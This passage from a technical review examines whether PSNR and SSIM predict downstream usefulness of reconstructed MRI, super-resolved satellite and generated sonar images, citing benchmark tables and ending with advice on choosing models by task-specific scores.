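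Wang and colleagues found that S3 did better than S2 on the 5% of cases with the lowest SSIM, which may also help explain why the radiologists liked S3. A radiologist could well prefer reconstructions from a team with a slightly lower average but fewer bad failures, and an average score does not show how often a team fails badly.

The ratings differed more from the metrics on the reference images, which the radiologists scored below all five teams' images in both tasks (4.53 in Task 1 and 4.47 in Task 2). The teams' images were most consistently rated higher for side views of the aorta, where the standard reconstruction used to make the reference had left uneven brightness inside the vessel. Wang and colleagues think that the models had learned from cleaner types of scan and applied this to the poorer ones. SSIM tended to fall as the ratings rose past those of the reference. Su and colleagues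 suspected the same problem with flawed references in their photographs.

However, the radiologists rated artefacts, noise and texture, so they might have rated a smoother image higher even if it was no more accurate. The dataset included only healthy volunteers, so the test could not show whether the cleaner images would have hidden disease. Wang and colleagues found over-smoothing in some of the worst cases from both S1 and S3.

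Rating the reference alongside the reconstructions is a useful check on the reference. *Physics-based simulation unlocks scaling laws for generalizable MRI reconstruction* (2026) describes a reader study that mixes anonymous reference images with the models' outputs, partly to check whether readers consistently score the reference highest. Its readers also distinguish images that would support a firm diagnosis from those good enough only for screening, a difference that a ranking can't show.

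### Segmenting knees from incomplete data

Segmentation programs avoid the problem of personal taste, because researchers can compare their outlines with those drawn by experts. The usual measure is the Dice score. If *A* is the set of voxels that the program marks as cartilage, for example, and *B* is the set that the expert marks, then:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}$$

If the program marks 100 voxels, the expert marks 80, and 72 are in both sets, the Dice score is (2 × 72)/(100 + 80), or 0.80. For a single type of tissue, the Dice score is the same as the F1 score in the road-mapping example.

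Morshuis, Hein and Baumgartner (2025), in *Understanding Benefits and Pitfalls of Current Methods*, compared seven ways to segment knee scans with missing k-space data. They used two datasets with expert outlines, K2S (299 usable scans) and SKM-TEA (155). In an earlier contest on the K2S data, the winning team had the best segmentations but the lowest reconstruction fidelity of all the entrants, and the third-place team skipped reconstruction altogether. The entrants had also trained their networks in different ways, so nobody could tell whether the reconstructions or the training explained the result. Morshuis and colleagues therefore rebuilt all the methods on the same segmentation software with the same training procedure.

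The simplest method fills the missing k-space with zeros, and a network learns to segment the flawed images that result. Three others reconstruct the image, then train the same kind of segmentation network on the output. One of these uses a U-Net trained on MSE. Another is compressed sensing, an older technique that involves no training and searches for an image that fits the recorded data and has a simple structure, with few edges for instance. The third is an unrolled network, which alternates between U-Nets and steps that pull the image back towards the recorded data. The remaining three methods combine the reconstruction and segmentation networks in one system. These are the results for SKM-TEA at 16-fold acceleration:

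| Method | PSNR in dB | SSIM | Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros for missing data | 27.6 | 0.692 | 0.837 |
| U-Net | **29.7** | **0.750** | 0.839 |
| Compressed sensing | 27.9 | 0.632 | 0.839 |
| Unrolled network | 29.5 | 0.645 | **0.843** |
| RecSeg (combined) | 29.4 | 0.739 | 0.816 |
| TwoDec (combined) | 28.1 | 0.737 | 0.811 |
| RegSeg (combined) | 24.8 | 0.509 | 0.838 |

Compressed sensing had a much lower SSIM than the U-Net but the same Dice score. RecSeg and TwoDec were second and third on SSIM and had the worst Dice scores. RegSeg, which won the K2S contest, trains both networks only for segmentation in the second half of training. Its intermediate images look little like the reference, but it segmented about as well as most other methods.

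Most of the Dice differences are too small to support a ranking. Only the unrolled network was significantly better than the zero-filled baseline at this acceleration. Even on complete scans, the segmentation network reached a Dice score of just 0.854, so better images could have raised the baseline's score by less than 0.02. The low scores of RecSeg and TwoDec may come from training one system for two goals rather than from the quality of their images. Morshuis and colleagues found that giving segmentation more weight in TwoDec's training raised its Dice score and worsened its reconstructions.

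A clearer reversal occurred on K2S at 128-fold acceleration. The compressed-sensing images had a lower PSNR than the zero-filled images (29.5 against 30.2 dB) and a slightly lower SSIM (0.716 against 0.725). But the segmentation network did significantly better on the compressed-sensing images, with a Dice score of 0.909 against 0.901.

Morshuis and colleagues think that compressed sensing and the unrolled network do well because they keep the image consistent with the recorded k-space data. This is plausible, but the U-Net has no such constraint and reached 0.910 at 128-fold acceleration. Another explanation is that segmentation networks can adapt to the images they are trained on. Even zero-filled images contain all the recorded data, which is enough to outline a bone. A radiologist trained on ordinary scans could not adapt this way, so these results do not show that radiologists would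 do as well with low-SSIM images.

The researchers also report no positive correlation between PSNR and Dice. The Spearman correlations ranged from 0 to −0.20, and none was statistically significant. The researchers calculated them across individual scans within each method, so they measure whether scans with higher PSNR are easier to segment, not whether models with higher PSNR segment better. Each test set also had fewer than 40 scans, too few to detect a weak relationship.

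PSNR and Dice scores do move together over a wide enough range. Between 8-fold and 128-fold acceleration on K2S, the U-Net's PSNR fell from 37.6 to 32.8 dB and its Dice score from 0.938 to 0.910. PSNR correctly ranked the faster scans as worse, but its drop overstated the effect on segmenting bones and cartilage, which are large compared with most lesions.

### SSIM in the part of the image that matters

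Part of the disagreement may come from averaging over the whole image. *The object detection method aids in image reconstruction evaluation and clinical interpretation* (2024) tested a program that draws boxes around abnormalities of the meniscus, a pad of cartilage in the knee. Whole-image SSIM correlated moderately with the program's mean average precision, which summarises how many abnormalities it finds and how many of its boxes are correct. Its correlation with the program's F1 score was low and not statistically significant. When the researchers calculated SSIM only inside the boxes, it correlated strongly with mean average precision and moderately with F1.

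They also added noise to the images. Detection changed less with SSIM when the images were already good, but fell sharply once SSIM was low. This fits the results from the fastMRI challenges, where large gaps in score were much more informative than differences between high scores. It also suggests that the region where researchers compute SSIM is more of a problem than SSIM itself. But computing SSIM around an abnormality, like computing PSNR around an infarct, requires knowing where the abnormality is.

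### How rarely researchers make the comparison

The competitions are unusual in having both pixel scores and radiologists' assessments. Mai and colleagues reviewed 263 studies of brain MRI reconstruction published between 1995 and 2026 and found a pixel score and a reader assessment on the same data in only 18 (6.8%). None of the 263 reported a rank correlation between a pixel score and radiologists' diagnostic assessments of deep-learning reconstructions.

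The share of studies with any reader assessment varied with the type of method:

| Type of method | Studies | With a reader assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed sensing and parallel imaging | 93 | 24 (26%) |
| Generative models | 80 | 9 (11%) |
| Unrolled networks | 37 | 4 (11%) |
| Self-supervised networks, which learn without complete reference scans | 17 | 0 |

Generative models were among the types that radiologists assessed least often, although 39% of the studies on them mentioned hallucinations or unstable results. Radiologists assessed unrolled networks about as rarely. They assessed compressed sensing more often, perhaps partly because it is already in clinical use. Studies of it are more likely to appear in clinical imaging journals, which reported reader assessments nearly three times as often as engineering venues did.

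The counts are minimums. Mai and colleagues assigned the labels from titles, abstracts and index terms, so a paper that reported PSNR only in its results tables would count as having no pixel score. They recorded no pixel score for 39 of the 57 studies with readers, a figure they consider implausible. The true number of studies with both readers and a pixel score is probably well above 18. Mai and colleagues did not estimate the labels' reliability, and they could not obtain 81 papers that might have qualified. Reader studies were more common in subscription journals, so the missing papers probably lower the count further.

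The counts also don't show how often radiologists and pixel scores disagree, because studies without readers didn't compare the two. In the 2020 fastMRI challenge, the image that radiologists chose as best also had the highest SSIM in 16 of 18 scans. Mai and colleagues describe the agreement between radiologists and pixel scores as weak wherever anyone has measured it, but the *W* values they cite from that challenge measure agreement among radiologists.

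Evidence from other kinds of image damage is less favourable to PSNR and SSIM. *Agreement of Image Quality Metrics with Radiological Evaluation* (2024), which concerns scans spoiled by patients' movement, cites two studies in which SSIM and PSNR matched radiologists' judgments less well than other metrics that use a reference image. Radiologists' agreement with each other also depends on how they are asked to judge the images. Mai and colleagues describe an experiment on artificially damaged images in which radiologists agreed 70% of the time when ranking images but only 25% when scoring them on a scale. Some of that gap is expected, because two people who guess will agree more often on which of two images is better than on a score with several possible values. The gap still suggests that small differences in average ratings, like those between the leading CMRxRecon teams, deserve less trust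 than a ranking on which most of the panel agrees.

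## Do satellite and sonar images with better pixel scores give better maps and detections?

For satellite images, a large difference in PSNR usually predicts which model's images give better maps, but a small difference often doesn't. In GeoSR-Bench, the model with the highest PSNR was rarely much worse than the best model for land-cover maps, but it could be a poor choice for estimating tree height. Many sharpened images gave no better maps than the satellite images they were made from. In a study of generated sonar images, the version with the best pixel scores gave the best object detection in only one of six tests.

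### How GeoSR-Bench works

Li and colleagues collected pairs of images from about 36,000 places, some pairing MODIS with Landsat-8 and the others pairing Sentinel-2 with NAIP. They trained nine super-resolution models on about 20,000 of these pairs. Five are regression models that minimise the absolute pixel error: the transformers ATD, RGT, CFAT and CAMixer, and SRNO, a neural operator that treats an image as a continuous function. ESRGAN and SeD are GANs, while BiDiff and UPSR are diffusion models.

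The other 16,000 or so places have labels for ten tasks. The five for the MODIS pair are mapping rivers, urban land cover and crop types, and estimating plant growth and tree height. The five for the Sentinel-2 pair are mapping buildings, roads and two kinds of regional land cover, and estimating tree height.

Li and colleagues made the maps with the networks U-Net, SegFormer and Swin Transformer. They first trained each network on real high-resolution images, then fine-tuned it on the output of each super-resolution model to adapt it to that model's quirks. This gave 270 combinations of nine super-resolution models, three networks and ten tasks. For comparison, they ran each task on the unsharpened images, as an expected lower limit, and on the real high-resolution images, as an expected upper limit.

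PSNR has an extra problem here because the Sentinel-2 and NAIP sensors record the same scene differently. Sentinel-2 looks down through the whole atmosphere, while NAIP aircraft fly below most of it. A model can place every road correctly and still get a lower PSNR because its colours differ slightly from those in the NAIP image. *Toward task-driven satellite image super-resolution* (2025) argues that PSNR and SSIM are not robust enough for such image pairs.

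### F1 and the road maps

F1, the score for the road maps, has the same formula as the Dice score for tissue outlines. It compares the pixels that the network marks as road with the pixels that really are road. A blank map scores 0, so F1 gives no credit for leaving out a road whose position is uncertain, whereas MSE often does. For maps with several classes, Li and colleagues average F1 over the classes, and for plant growth and tree height they use the mean absolute error.

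These are the results for roads in southern Texas. The table leaves out CFAT, CAMixer and SRNO, which all scored close to ATD.

| Images | PSNR in dB | SSIM | F1, U-Net | F1, SegFormer | F1, Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGT (regression) | **18.28** | **0.38** | **0.62** | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| SeD (GAN) | 17.92 | 0.34 | 0.61 | **0.65** | **0.69** |
| ATD (regression) | 17.89 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
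| UPSR (diffusion) | 17.44 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| ESRGAN (GAN) | 15.65 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| BiDiff (diffusion) | 10.33 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Unsharpened Sentinel-2 | – | – | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| Real NAIP | – | – | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

PSNR and SSIM both rank ATD and UPSR in the opposite order from F1. The F1 gap between the two is largest with U-Net, at 0.09, and smallest with Swin, at 0.02. SeD and ATD have nearly the same PSNR, and SSIM ranks ATD above SeD, but SeD's F1 is 0.07 to 0.11 higher.

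Li and colleagues attribute SeD's success to sharper boundaries around small features such as roads and buildings. ESRGAN and BiDiff gave the worst maps, so the table doesn't show that generative models are better in general.

### Choosing the model with the highest PSNR

PSNR matched map quality more closely on the MODIS tasks. ATD, RGT, CAMixer and SRNO had the highest PSNR and usually gave the best maps. BiDiff had a PSNR of 10 dB or less on all five tasks, and its maps were the worst or close to the worst on most of them.

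Picking the model with the highest PSNR would have worked reasonably well for classification. In the published results, that model gave the best result, alone or tied, in 12 of the 30 combinations of task and mapping network, compared with about three or four for a random choice among the nine models. In the 21 combinations that involve classification, its F1 was always within 0.03 of the best.

Tree height in the NAIP images is the exception. SRNO had the highest PSNR, almost 4 dB above UPSR's, but its error with SegFormer was 90% larger than UPSR's. With Swin, SRNO had the largest error of all nine models. Part of this may be chance, because SegFormer's errors on this task were erratic, even though the scores are averages of three training runs. For example, CFAT's error was 8.59 with SegFormer and 1.91 with U-Net.

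### Sharpened and unsharpened images

The unsharpened image beat the output of all nine super-resolution models in eight of the 30 combinations: four tasks with U-Net, three with Swin and one with SegFormer.

The choice of mapping network also affects how useful sharpening seems. SegFormer did poorly on unsharpened Sentinel-2 images, with an F1 of 0.12 for buildings, compared with 0.50 for Swin. Li and colleagues used SegFormer for their summary charts because it showed the largest gains. For roads, SeD's images closed 55% of the gap in mapping scores between unsharpened and real high-resolution images with SegFormer, but only 22% with Swin.

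A user would normally choose the network that works best on the images available. This table therefore gives the best result that any of the three networks reached on each kind of image:

| Task | Unsharpened | Best sharpened | Real high-resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| *F1 or mean F1 (higher is better)* | | | |
| Rivers | 0.74 | **0.75** | 0.95 |
| Urban land cover | **0.41** | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Crop types | **0.52** | 0.51 | 0.66 |
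| Buildings | 0.50 | **0.51** | 0.82 |
| Roads | 0.64 | **0.69** | 0.87 |
| Vermont land cover | **0.46** | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Chesapeake land cover | 0.39 | **0.40** | 0.51 |
| *Error (lower is better)* | | | |
| Plant growth, from MODIS | 3.12 | **2.13** | 2.82 |
| Tree height, from MODIS | 6.41 | **4.88** | 4.99 |
| Tree height, from Sentinel-2 | **1.85** | 1.91 | 1.55 |

Sharpening clearly helped on three tasks: roads, plant growth and tree height from MODIS. On the other seven, the difference was small and could be in either direction. The comparison is slightly biased towards sharpening, because the middle column shows the best of 27 results and the first column the best of only three.

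For plant growth and tree height from MODIS, the best sharpened images gave better results than the real Landsat-8 images. Li and colleagues suggest that the models' output is less noisy than a real satellite image. The networks also had a second round of training on the sharpened images, which might have helped.

An image can have an ordinary PSNR and still be almost useless for a task. When Li and colleagues tried to map individual dead trees, images sharpened by ATD had a PSNR of 18.13 dB, similar to ATD's scores on the other Sentinel-2 tasks. But maps made from unsharpened images scored close to zero, and sharpening raised the score by at most 4 percentage points.

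Nuakoh and Afrifa-Yamoah (2026) found similarly small gains in *Super-resolution as Spatial Downscaling*. They shrank 50-centimetre satellite images by a factor of two or four and restored them with small regression networks. The networks raised PSNR by about 1.4 dB at a factor of two and 0.7 dB at a factor of four, compared with bicubic interpolation, which calculates each new pixel from the 16 nearest old ones. In separate tests of land-use classification on aerial photographs, the networks changed accuracy by −1.0 to +3.1 percentage points, and only 7 of 24 comparisons were statistically significant. None of the 16 comparisons on detecting new buildings was significant.

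These tasks left little room for improvement. A network fine-tuned on each kind of image classified land use with about 98% accuracy for every kind, even images enlarged by repeating pixels.

Images with higher PSNR could give someone monitoring construction more false alarms. Nuakoh and Afrifa-Yamoah saved two copies of each unchanged scene at different JPEG qualities and restored each copy separately, using either interpolation or learned models, which had higher PSNR. Interpolation reduced the difference between the copies to 0.82–0.84 times its original size, while the learned models enlarged it to about 1.4 times. At a factor of four, a change detector wrongly reported new buildings in 3.2% of the interpolated scenes and 5.8% to 8.8% of those restored by the learned models.

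### The semivariogram

Li and colleagues also tested whether each model reproduced the texture of the landscape, using a statistic from mining and geology called the semivariogram. It measures how different two pixels tend to be when they are a distance *h* apart:

$$\gamma(h) = \frac{1}{2N(h)}\sum_{(i,j)}(z_i-z_j)^2$$

Here $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the values of two pixels separated by *h*, and *N*(*h*) is the number of such pairs. Nearby pixels are usually similar, so the curve starts low, rises with distance and levels off where pixels are no longer correlated. Li and colleagues calculated the curve for each model's output and for the real image, then ranked the models by the area between the two curves.

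Like a power spectrum, the semivariogram does not depend on where the features are. For example, in a striped field whose pixels alternate between 0 and 10, $\gamma$ is 50 at a distance of one pixel and 0 at a distance of two. If a model shifts all the stripes by one pixel, every pixel is wrong by 10, but the semivariogram does not change. A uniform field of 5 has a lower MSE, 25 instead of 100, but its semivariogram is zero at every distance.

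ESRGAN came closest to the real semivariogram for both sensor pairs. ATD was the furthest from it for the Sentinel-2 pair, yet its images gave a higher F1 than ESRGAN's in all 21 classification combinations. On eight of the nine MODIS tasks, ESRGAN's maps were worse than maps from the unsharpened images. Choosing a model by texture alone would have been worse than choosing by PSNR. The semivariogram agreed better with task performance on several of the Sentinel-2 tasks, so its usefulness depended on the task.

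Nuakoh and Afrifa-Yamoah's measurements suggest why. When they enlarged satellite images four times with a version of ESRGAN, its texture was statistically closer to the real texture than any other method's, as measured by semivariogram error. It also restored about 78% of the variation at scales too fine for the input to record, compared with about 15% for the regression networks. But much of this fine detail was in the wrong place. On a scale where 1 means perfect alignment with the real detail, ESRGAN scored 0.21, plain interpolation 0.28 and the regression networks about 0.37. They did not run ESRGAN on the mapping tasks, so the link to its poor maps in GeoSR-Bench is an inference.

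### Correlations among the best models

Li and colleagues ranked the models by task performance and calculated the correlations between image scores and task performance for the top three, then recalculated them as they added the weaker models one at a time. Because the correlations among the top three were often weak or negative, they conclude that image scores give little guidance on the leading models.

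The conclusion is probably right, but correlations among three models are weak evidence for it. If two scores are unrelated and follow bell curves, the Pearson correlation among three models is 0.5 or more a third of the time, and −0.5 or less another third of the time. Li and colleagues label both as strong. Spearman's rank correlation is even less informative, because with three models and no ties it can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, all of which count as strong.

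Looking only at the best models also lowers the correlation, an effect called range restriction. If PSNR and task performance both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.8 across a very large group of models, the correlation is only about 0.58 among the third with the best task performance. PSNR is just as accurate for these models, but their performance differs less, so the same errors change the ranking more.

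A few very poor models can also raise the correlation. On the road maps made with SegFormer, the Pearson correlation between PSNR and F1 is 0.78 for all nine models, 0.70 without BiDiff, and 0.25 without both BiDiff and ESRGAN.

Researchers have found the same problems with automatic scores for text. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) examines BLEU, a score that compares a machine translation with a human one. For English to Kazakh, BLEU's correlation with human ratings was 0.85 with all systems included and 0.58 without the outliers. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (2020), the correlations between automatic scores and human judgments fell on two datasets as the comparison narrowed to the best systems, and some became negative. On another dataset, several scores correlated better with human judgments among the best systems.

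In practice, a developer sees the PSNR before knowing which model will do best on the task. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) addresses the same situation in text summarization and compares only pairs of systems with similar automatic scores. For these pairs, the correlation between human judgments and ROUGE, a common score for summaries, was close to zero.

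For the road maps made with SegFormer, the nine models form 36 pairs. In the 18 pairs that differ by more than 0.5 dB, the model with the higher PSNR always has the higher F1. In the 18 closer pairs, PSNR predicts F1 no better than chance. The model with the higher PSNR has the higher F1 in nine of them, the lower F1 in eight, and the same F1 in one.

The 0.5 dB limit is not a general rule. On the Vermont land-cover maps, SeD had the best F1 with all three networks, although its PSNR was 0.84 dB below RGT's.

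### Mapping networks trained only on real images

GeoSR-Bench lets the mapping network adapt to each model's output, but many users will run an existing network on sharpened images without retraining it. Nuakoh and Afrifa-Yamoah found that this can greatly reduce accuracy. On images enlarged four times by repeating pixels, a land-use classifier trained on such images was 84.5% accurate, while one trained on real high-resolution images was 11.5% accurate. With bicubic interpolation, the two figures were 94.5% and 81.1%.

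In *Beyond Pretty Pictures*, Retnanto, Le and colleagues (2025) tested super-resolution without retraining the mapping network. They sharpened Sentinel-2 images of Hanoi from 10 metres to 2.5 metres and compared the results with images from Pléiades Neo, a commercial satellite. A network trained on the Pléiades Neo images then mapped seven types of land cover. They scored the maps by intersection over union (IoU), averaged over the classes. For each class, IoU is the area that both the map and the labels assign to it, divided by the area that either assigns to it.

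| Images | PSNR in dB | SSIM | LPIPS (lower is better) | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighResNet | **16.97** | 0.415 | 0.490 | 0.387 |
| SEN4X | 16.68 | **0.419** | **0.444** | **0.516** |
| ESRGAN | 16.63 | 0.416 | 0.459 | 0.493 |
| SEN4X, late fusion | 16.47 | 0.416 | 0.461 | 0.500 |
| Swin2SR | 16.40 | 0.411 | 0.470 | 0.489 |
| Bicubic interpolation | 16.01 | 0.369 | 0.547 | 0.278 |
| Real Pléiades Neo | – | – | – | 0.663 |

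HighResNet, which merges eight images of the same place taken at different times, had the best PSNR and the worst maps of the learned models. Swin2SR, which uses a single image, had the lowest PSNR of the learned models, but its mean IoU was 0.10 higher than HighResNet's. Results varied far less than this across five training runs of each model, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

Retnanto and colleagues think that HighResNet's images are blurrier, which PSNR rewards. HighResNet also had the best result among the learned models on a score designed to detect invented detail, but plain interpolation did better still because it adds no detail. Ranking the models by LPIPS gave nearly the same order as ranking them by map quality, perhaps because LPIPS and the mapping network both rely on features learned by neural networks.

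The conflict with PSNR comes mostly from HighResNet. PSNR and mean IoU rank the other four learned models in the same order, except that ESRGAN and the late-fusion version of SEN4X swap places. The mapping network had not been trained on blurred images, so it might have done better on HighResNet's output after some retraining.

Sun, Que and colleagues (2026) found a similar conflict in *InfScene-SR*, also without retraining. They coarsened a NAIP scene of the Californian coast by a factor of five and restored it by interpolation and with a diffusion model. A network trained on real NAIP images then outlined iceplant, an invasive species, in each version. Interpolation had the best PSNR, but the network outlined the plant more accurately on the diffusion model's sharper image, with an IoU within 0.003 of its result on the real image. The test covered one scene and one species, and enlarging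 five times is much easier than the 16.7 times in GeoSR-Bench.

### Generated sonar images

Underwater robots use sonar because cameras work poorly in murky water. Collecting and labelling real sonar images is expensive, so some researchers generate artificial ones. In *Beyond Pixel Similarity*, Keen, Fraz and Berns (2026) tested whether pixel scores identify the best generator.

The researchers used Pix2Pix, a GAN that turns one kind of image into another. From a mask showing only where the objects were, the generator produced a matching sonar image. All the versions had the same generator design and differed only in how much of the image the discriminator judged at a time: single pixels in PixelGAN, patches 16 or 70 pixels wide in PatchGAN-16 and PatchGAN-70, and the whole image in ImageGAN. The training also penalised the absolute difference between the generated and real images.

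The researchers used one dataset of debris in a test pool and another of objects in a river. They trained three object detectors, YOLOX-S, YOLOX-L and Faster R-CNN, on real sonar images only, then ran them on the generated images. They scored the detectors by average precision (AP), which is higher when a detector finds more of the objects, raises fewer false alarms and places its boxes more accurately.

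| Dataset and model | PSNR in dB | SSIM | AP, YOLOX-S | AP, YOLOX-L | AP, Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool, PixelGAN | **24.27** | **0.586** | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Pool, PatchGAN-16 | 23.09 | 0.546 | **0.81** | **0.76** | 0.66 |
| Pool, PatchGAN-70 | 23.56 | 0.561 | **0.81** | 0.72 | **0.67** |
| Pool, ImageGAN | 23.19 | 0.548 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| River, PixelGAN | 31.85 | 0.755 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
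| River, PatchGAN-16 | 31.00 | 0.729 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| River, PatchGAN-70 | 31.33 | 0.749 | **0.72** | **0.74** | 0.58 |
| River, ImageGAN | **32.03** | **0.760** | 0.68 | 0.69 | **0.64** |

On both datasets, the models ranked differently by pixel scores than by detection AP. In the pool, PixelGAN had the best PSNR and SSIM but the lowest AP with both YOLOX detectors, and its images looked more blurred. PatchGAN-16 had the worst pixel scores there but the highest AP with YOLOX-L. In the river, ImageGAN had the best pixel scores, but PatchGAN-70 gave better detection with both YOLOX detectors. With Faster R-CNN, ImageGAN was also the best river model.

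The published PSNR values don't match the published MSEs. An MSE of 49.5 on 8-bit images corresponds to 31.2 dB, not the published 24.3 dB. Averaging the PSNR of each image could only raise the result, so the researchers must have used a different data range or scaled the images differently for the two scores. The order of the models is more reliable than the values.

The study also gives only one result for each combination and doesn't show how much retraining the GANs would change the scores. That matters most for small gaps, such as 0.66 against 0.67 with Faster R-CNN in the pool.

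The detection test is also hard to interpret because the table has no AP for the real sonar images. An AP of 0.81 could mean that the generated objects are realistic or that they are unusually easy to find. A generator that drew every object with an exaggerated outline might score very well. Artificial sonar images are also mainly useful for training detectors, but Keen and colleagues used artificial images to test detectors trained on real ones.

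## How should a model be chosen when the metrics disagree?

A model should be chosen by how well its images work in their intended application, with PSNR and SSIM used mainly to find models that have gone badly wrong. Application scores have weaknesses too, but most of these have practical remedies. PSNR and SSIM often miss detail that a generative model has invented, so the risk of invented detail is a weak reason to choose by those scores, even though it is the best argument for regression models.

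### Name the decision and its score

*Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) divides measures of medical image quality into task-based assessments, subjective opinions and quantitative metrics, and notes that the three do not always agree. Doctors order a scan to answer a question about a patient, and only a task-based assessment directly tests whether the question can be answered from the image.

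The question the images will be used to answer has to be specific, because different questions need different metrics. AUC is suitable for testing how well the images show whether a tumour is present, but if doctors need to know whether it has grown, the relevant metric is the error in its measured volume. A model that makes faint tumours brighter but blurs their edges could have a higher AUC than another model and a larger volume error.

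| Decision | Score | Output to test |
|---|---|---|
| Does the scan show a lesion? | AUC, preferably with the location unknown | The image that the doctor will read |
| Should the town put up flood barriers? | Average cost, given what barriers and floods cost the town | A probability from many samples |
| How much water will reach the reservoir? | Error in total rainfall | The average of many samples, or a regression map |
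| Where are the roads? | F1 from the mapping network that the user runs | The image that the network will receive |

Breger and colleagues advise checking whether the image is the final product. If a program will turn it into a volume or a map, the researcher can score the volume or the map.

It is best to decide how to score the models before seeing any results. If two equally good models are compared on five unrelated metrics, there is a 94% chance that both win at least one. A developer who picks the metric afterwards can therefore nearly always find one that favours the new model.

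### Include the raw input and the true image

A table that lists only reconstruction models can't show whether any of them improved on the unprocessed image. *Leveraging High-Activity Post-Therapeutic I-131 Scans for Deep Learning Reconstruction* (2026) tested networks that restore fast, noisy scans of patients with thyroid cancer. The unprocessed scans had a PSNR of 32.0 dB and an SSIM of 0.79. One network, trained on similarly noisy scans, made both scores worse (30.3 dB and 0.76). The best network, trained on the much stronger signals recorded after radioactive iodine treatment, improved them to 34.4 dB and 0.81.

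The true image shows how much improvement is possible. If *S* is the downstream score, the share of the gap that a model closes is:

$$\frac{S_{\text{model}}-S_{\text{input}}}{S_{\text{true}}-S_{\text{input}}}$$

A model that raises AUC from 0.70 to 0.75 closes a fifth of the gap to a full scan that reaches 0.95. If the full scan reaches only 0.71, the task is nearly useless for comparing reconstructions, and the model's apparent gain needs an explanation. A low score on the full scan points to a problem with the labels, the observer or the task.

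### Use PSNR and SSIM to find gross failures

Li and colleagues found that PSNR and SSIM agreed better with map quality when the comparison included weak models, which supports using these metrics to identify weak models. They are also quick to compute and can reveal simple mistakes. Another network in the thyroid study scored only 23.0 dB, probably because its output stayed at the brightness scale of its training images, which was six times too high. The low score was a good reason to inspect the network, but it did not show that the network had failed to preserve the anatomy.

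The limit on how far a model's PSNR may fall below the best model's has to be generous. A perfect posterior sample has twice the minimum MSE, which lowers its PSNR by about 3 dB, so a 1 dB limit would reject it. A PSNR below that of the raw input is a reason to inspect a generative model, but it doesn't prove that the model has failed.

Breger and colleagues also warn against testing a model with the metric used to train it. If a developer trained a network on SSIM, the network's SSIM score belongs with the validation results, and the final test should use other measures.

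### Check that the difference is larger than the variation

Training the same network twice gives two slightly different models. Suppose F1 varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.01. Two equally good designs, each trained once, will differ by 0.02 or more about 16% of the time. If the researcher trains each design five times and compares the averages, they will differ by that much only about 0.2% of the time.

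The models should also process the same images. In the thyroid study, the best network's PSNR was 2.4 dB higher than the raw scan's, while PSNR varied between patients with a standard deviation of 3.6 dB. The difference was still statistically significant because the researchers compared the two versions of each patient's scan instead of two separate averages.

Radiologists also disagree with each other. In the experiment on artificially damaged images that Mai and colleagues describe, the seven radiologists who ranked pairs of images agreed 61.5% of the time. If each choice was between two images and the radiologists' errors were independent, each radiologist picked the better image about 74% of the time, and a majority vote of all seven would pick it about 92% of the time.

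If the leading models are still indistinguishable, cost or speed can decide.

### Draw many samples from a random model

If the user will see one generated image per case, the researcher should generate several for each test case and score each one separately. One model might show a lesion in eight of every ten samples for each patient, while another always shows it in eight of ten patients and never in the other two. Both have an average detection rate of 80%, but repeated sampling can reveal the missed lesions only with the first model.

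If the user will see an average or a probability, the test should use the same number of samples as the user will. An estimate of a 10% probability has a standard error of about 7 percentage points with 20 samples and 3 points with 100. The researcher also needs many test cases to check whether the probabilities are calibrated.

### Objections to downstream scores

A downstream score depends on the network and labels used to compute it. In GeoSR-Bench, the benefit of sharpening depended heavily on the mapping network. A mapping agency can accept its network's influence on the score because it wants to know which images suit that network. A general benchmark should use several networks and report whether the models rank the same with each. Random label errors lower the scores of every model's images and of the true image. Systematic errors are harder to handle. If the people who drew the labels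 tended to smooth the outlines, the score could favour smooth images, and only a check of the labels would reveal it.

A model that does well on one task may do badly on another. In GeoSR-Bench, the model with the highest PSNR was usually close to the best for land cover but could be a bad choice for tree height. A developer with several uses in mind can test models on several tasks and report the results separately, since an average could hide a serious failure. If future uses are unknown, keeping the raw measurements lets someone reconstruct the images differently later.

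The most serious practical objection is cost, especially for radiologists' time. Researchers can limit it by testing in stages, using pixel scores to remove failed models and a model observer to compare the rest, then showing only the finalists to readers. The neural observer that Yu and colleagues trained could serve in the middle stage, but it missed a gain of 0.07 that human readers got from a U-Net at high acceleration, so a few human readings are needed to check it. These should include a model that scored poorly on PSNR but well with the observer, because the first stage may otherwise remove the model that doctors would have preferred.

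Finally, a downstream network can adapt to a reconstruction's artefacts. For example, a segmentation network can learn to outline bones in images that no radiologist would accept. The solution is to run the test with two networks. A network trained only on real images shows whether the reconstructions work with existing software, and one retrained on the reconstructions shows how much usable information they contain. Retraining the network on the raw input as well shows whether the reconstruction step is needed. If people will read the images, neither network can replace human readers in the evaluation.

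### The case against realistic images

A reader can tell from a blurred patch that the detail is unknown, but an invented blood vessel looks as convincing as a real one. If a lesion has a 10% chance of being present given the measurement, a perfect posterior sample shows a false lesion in 9% of such cases and misses a real one in another 9%. The posterior mean shows the same faint trace every time. Someone who will see only one image and can't check it may reasonably prefer the blurred image.

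Pixel scores can nevertheless be better for a hallucinated image than for a correct one. *HalluGen* (2025) compared diffusion model outputs that contained false detail with slightly blurred but correct images, using pictures of industrial products and brain scans. The hallucinated images scored better on PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS, probably because a false detail changes a small area, whereas blur changes every edge. *VHA* gives an example in which a reconstruction that turns a building into a rock formation has the higher PSNR.

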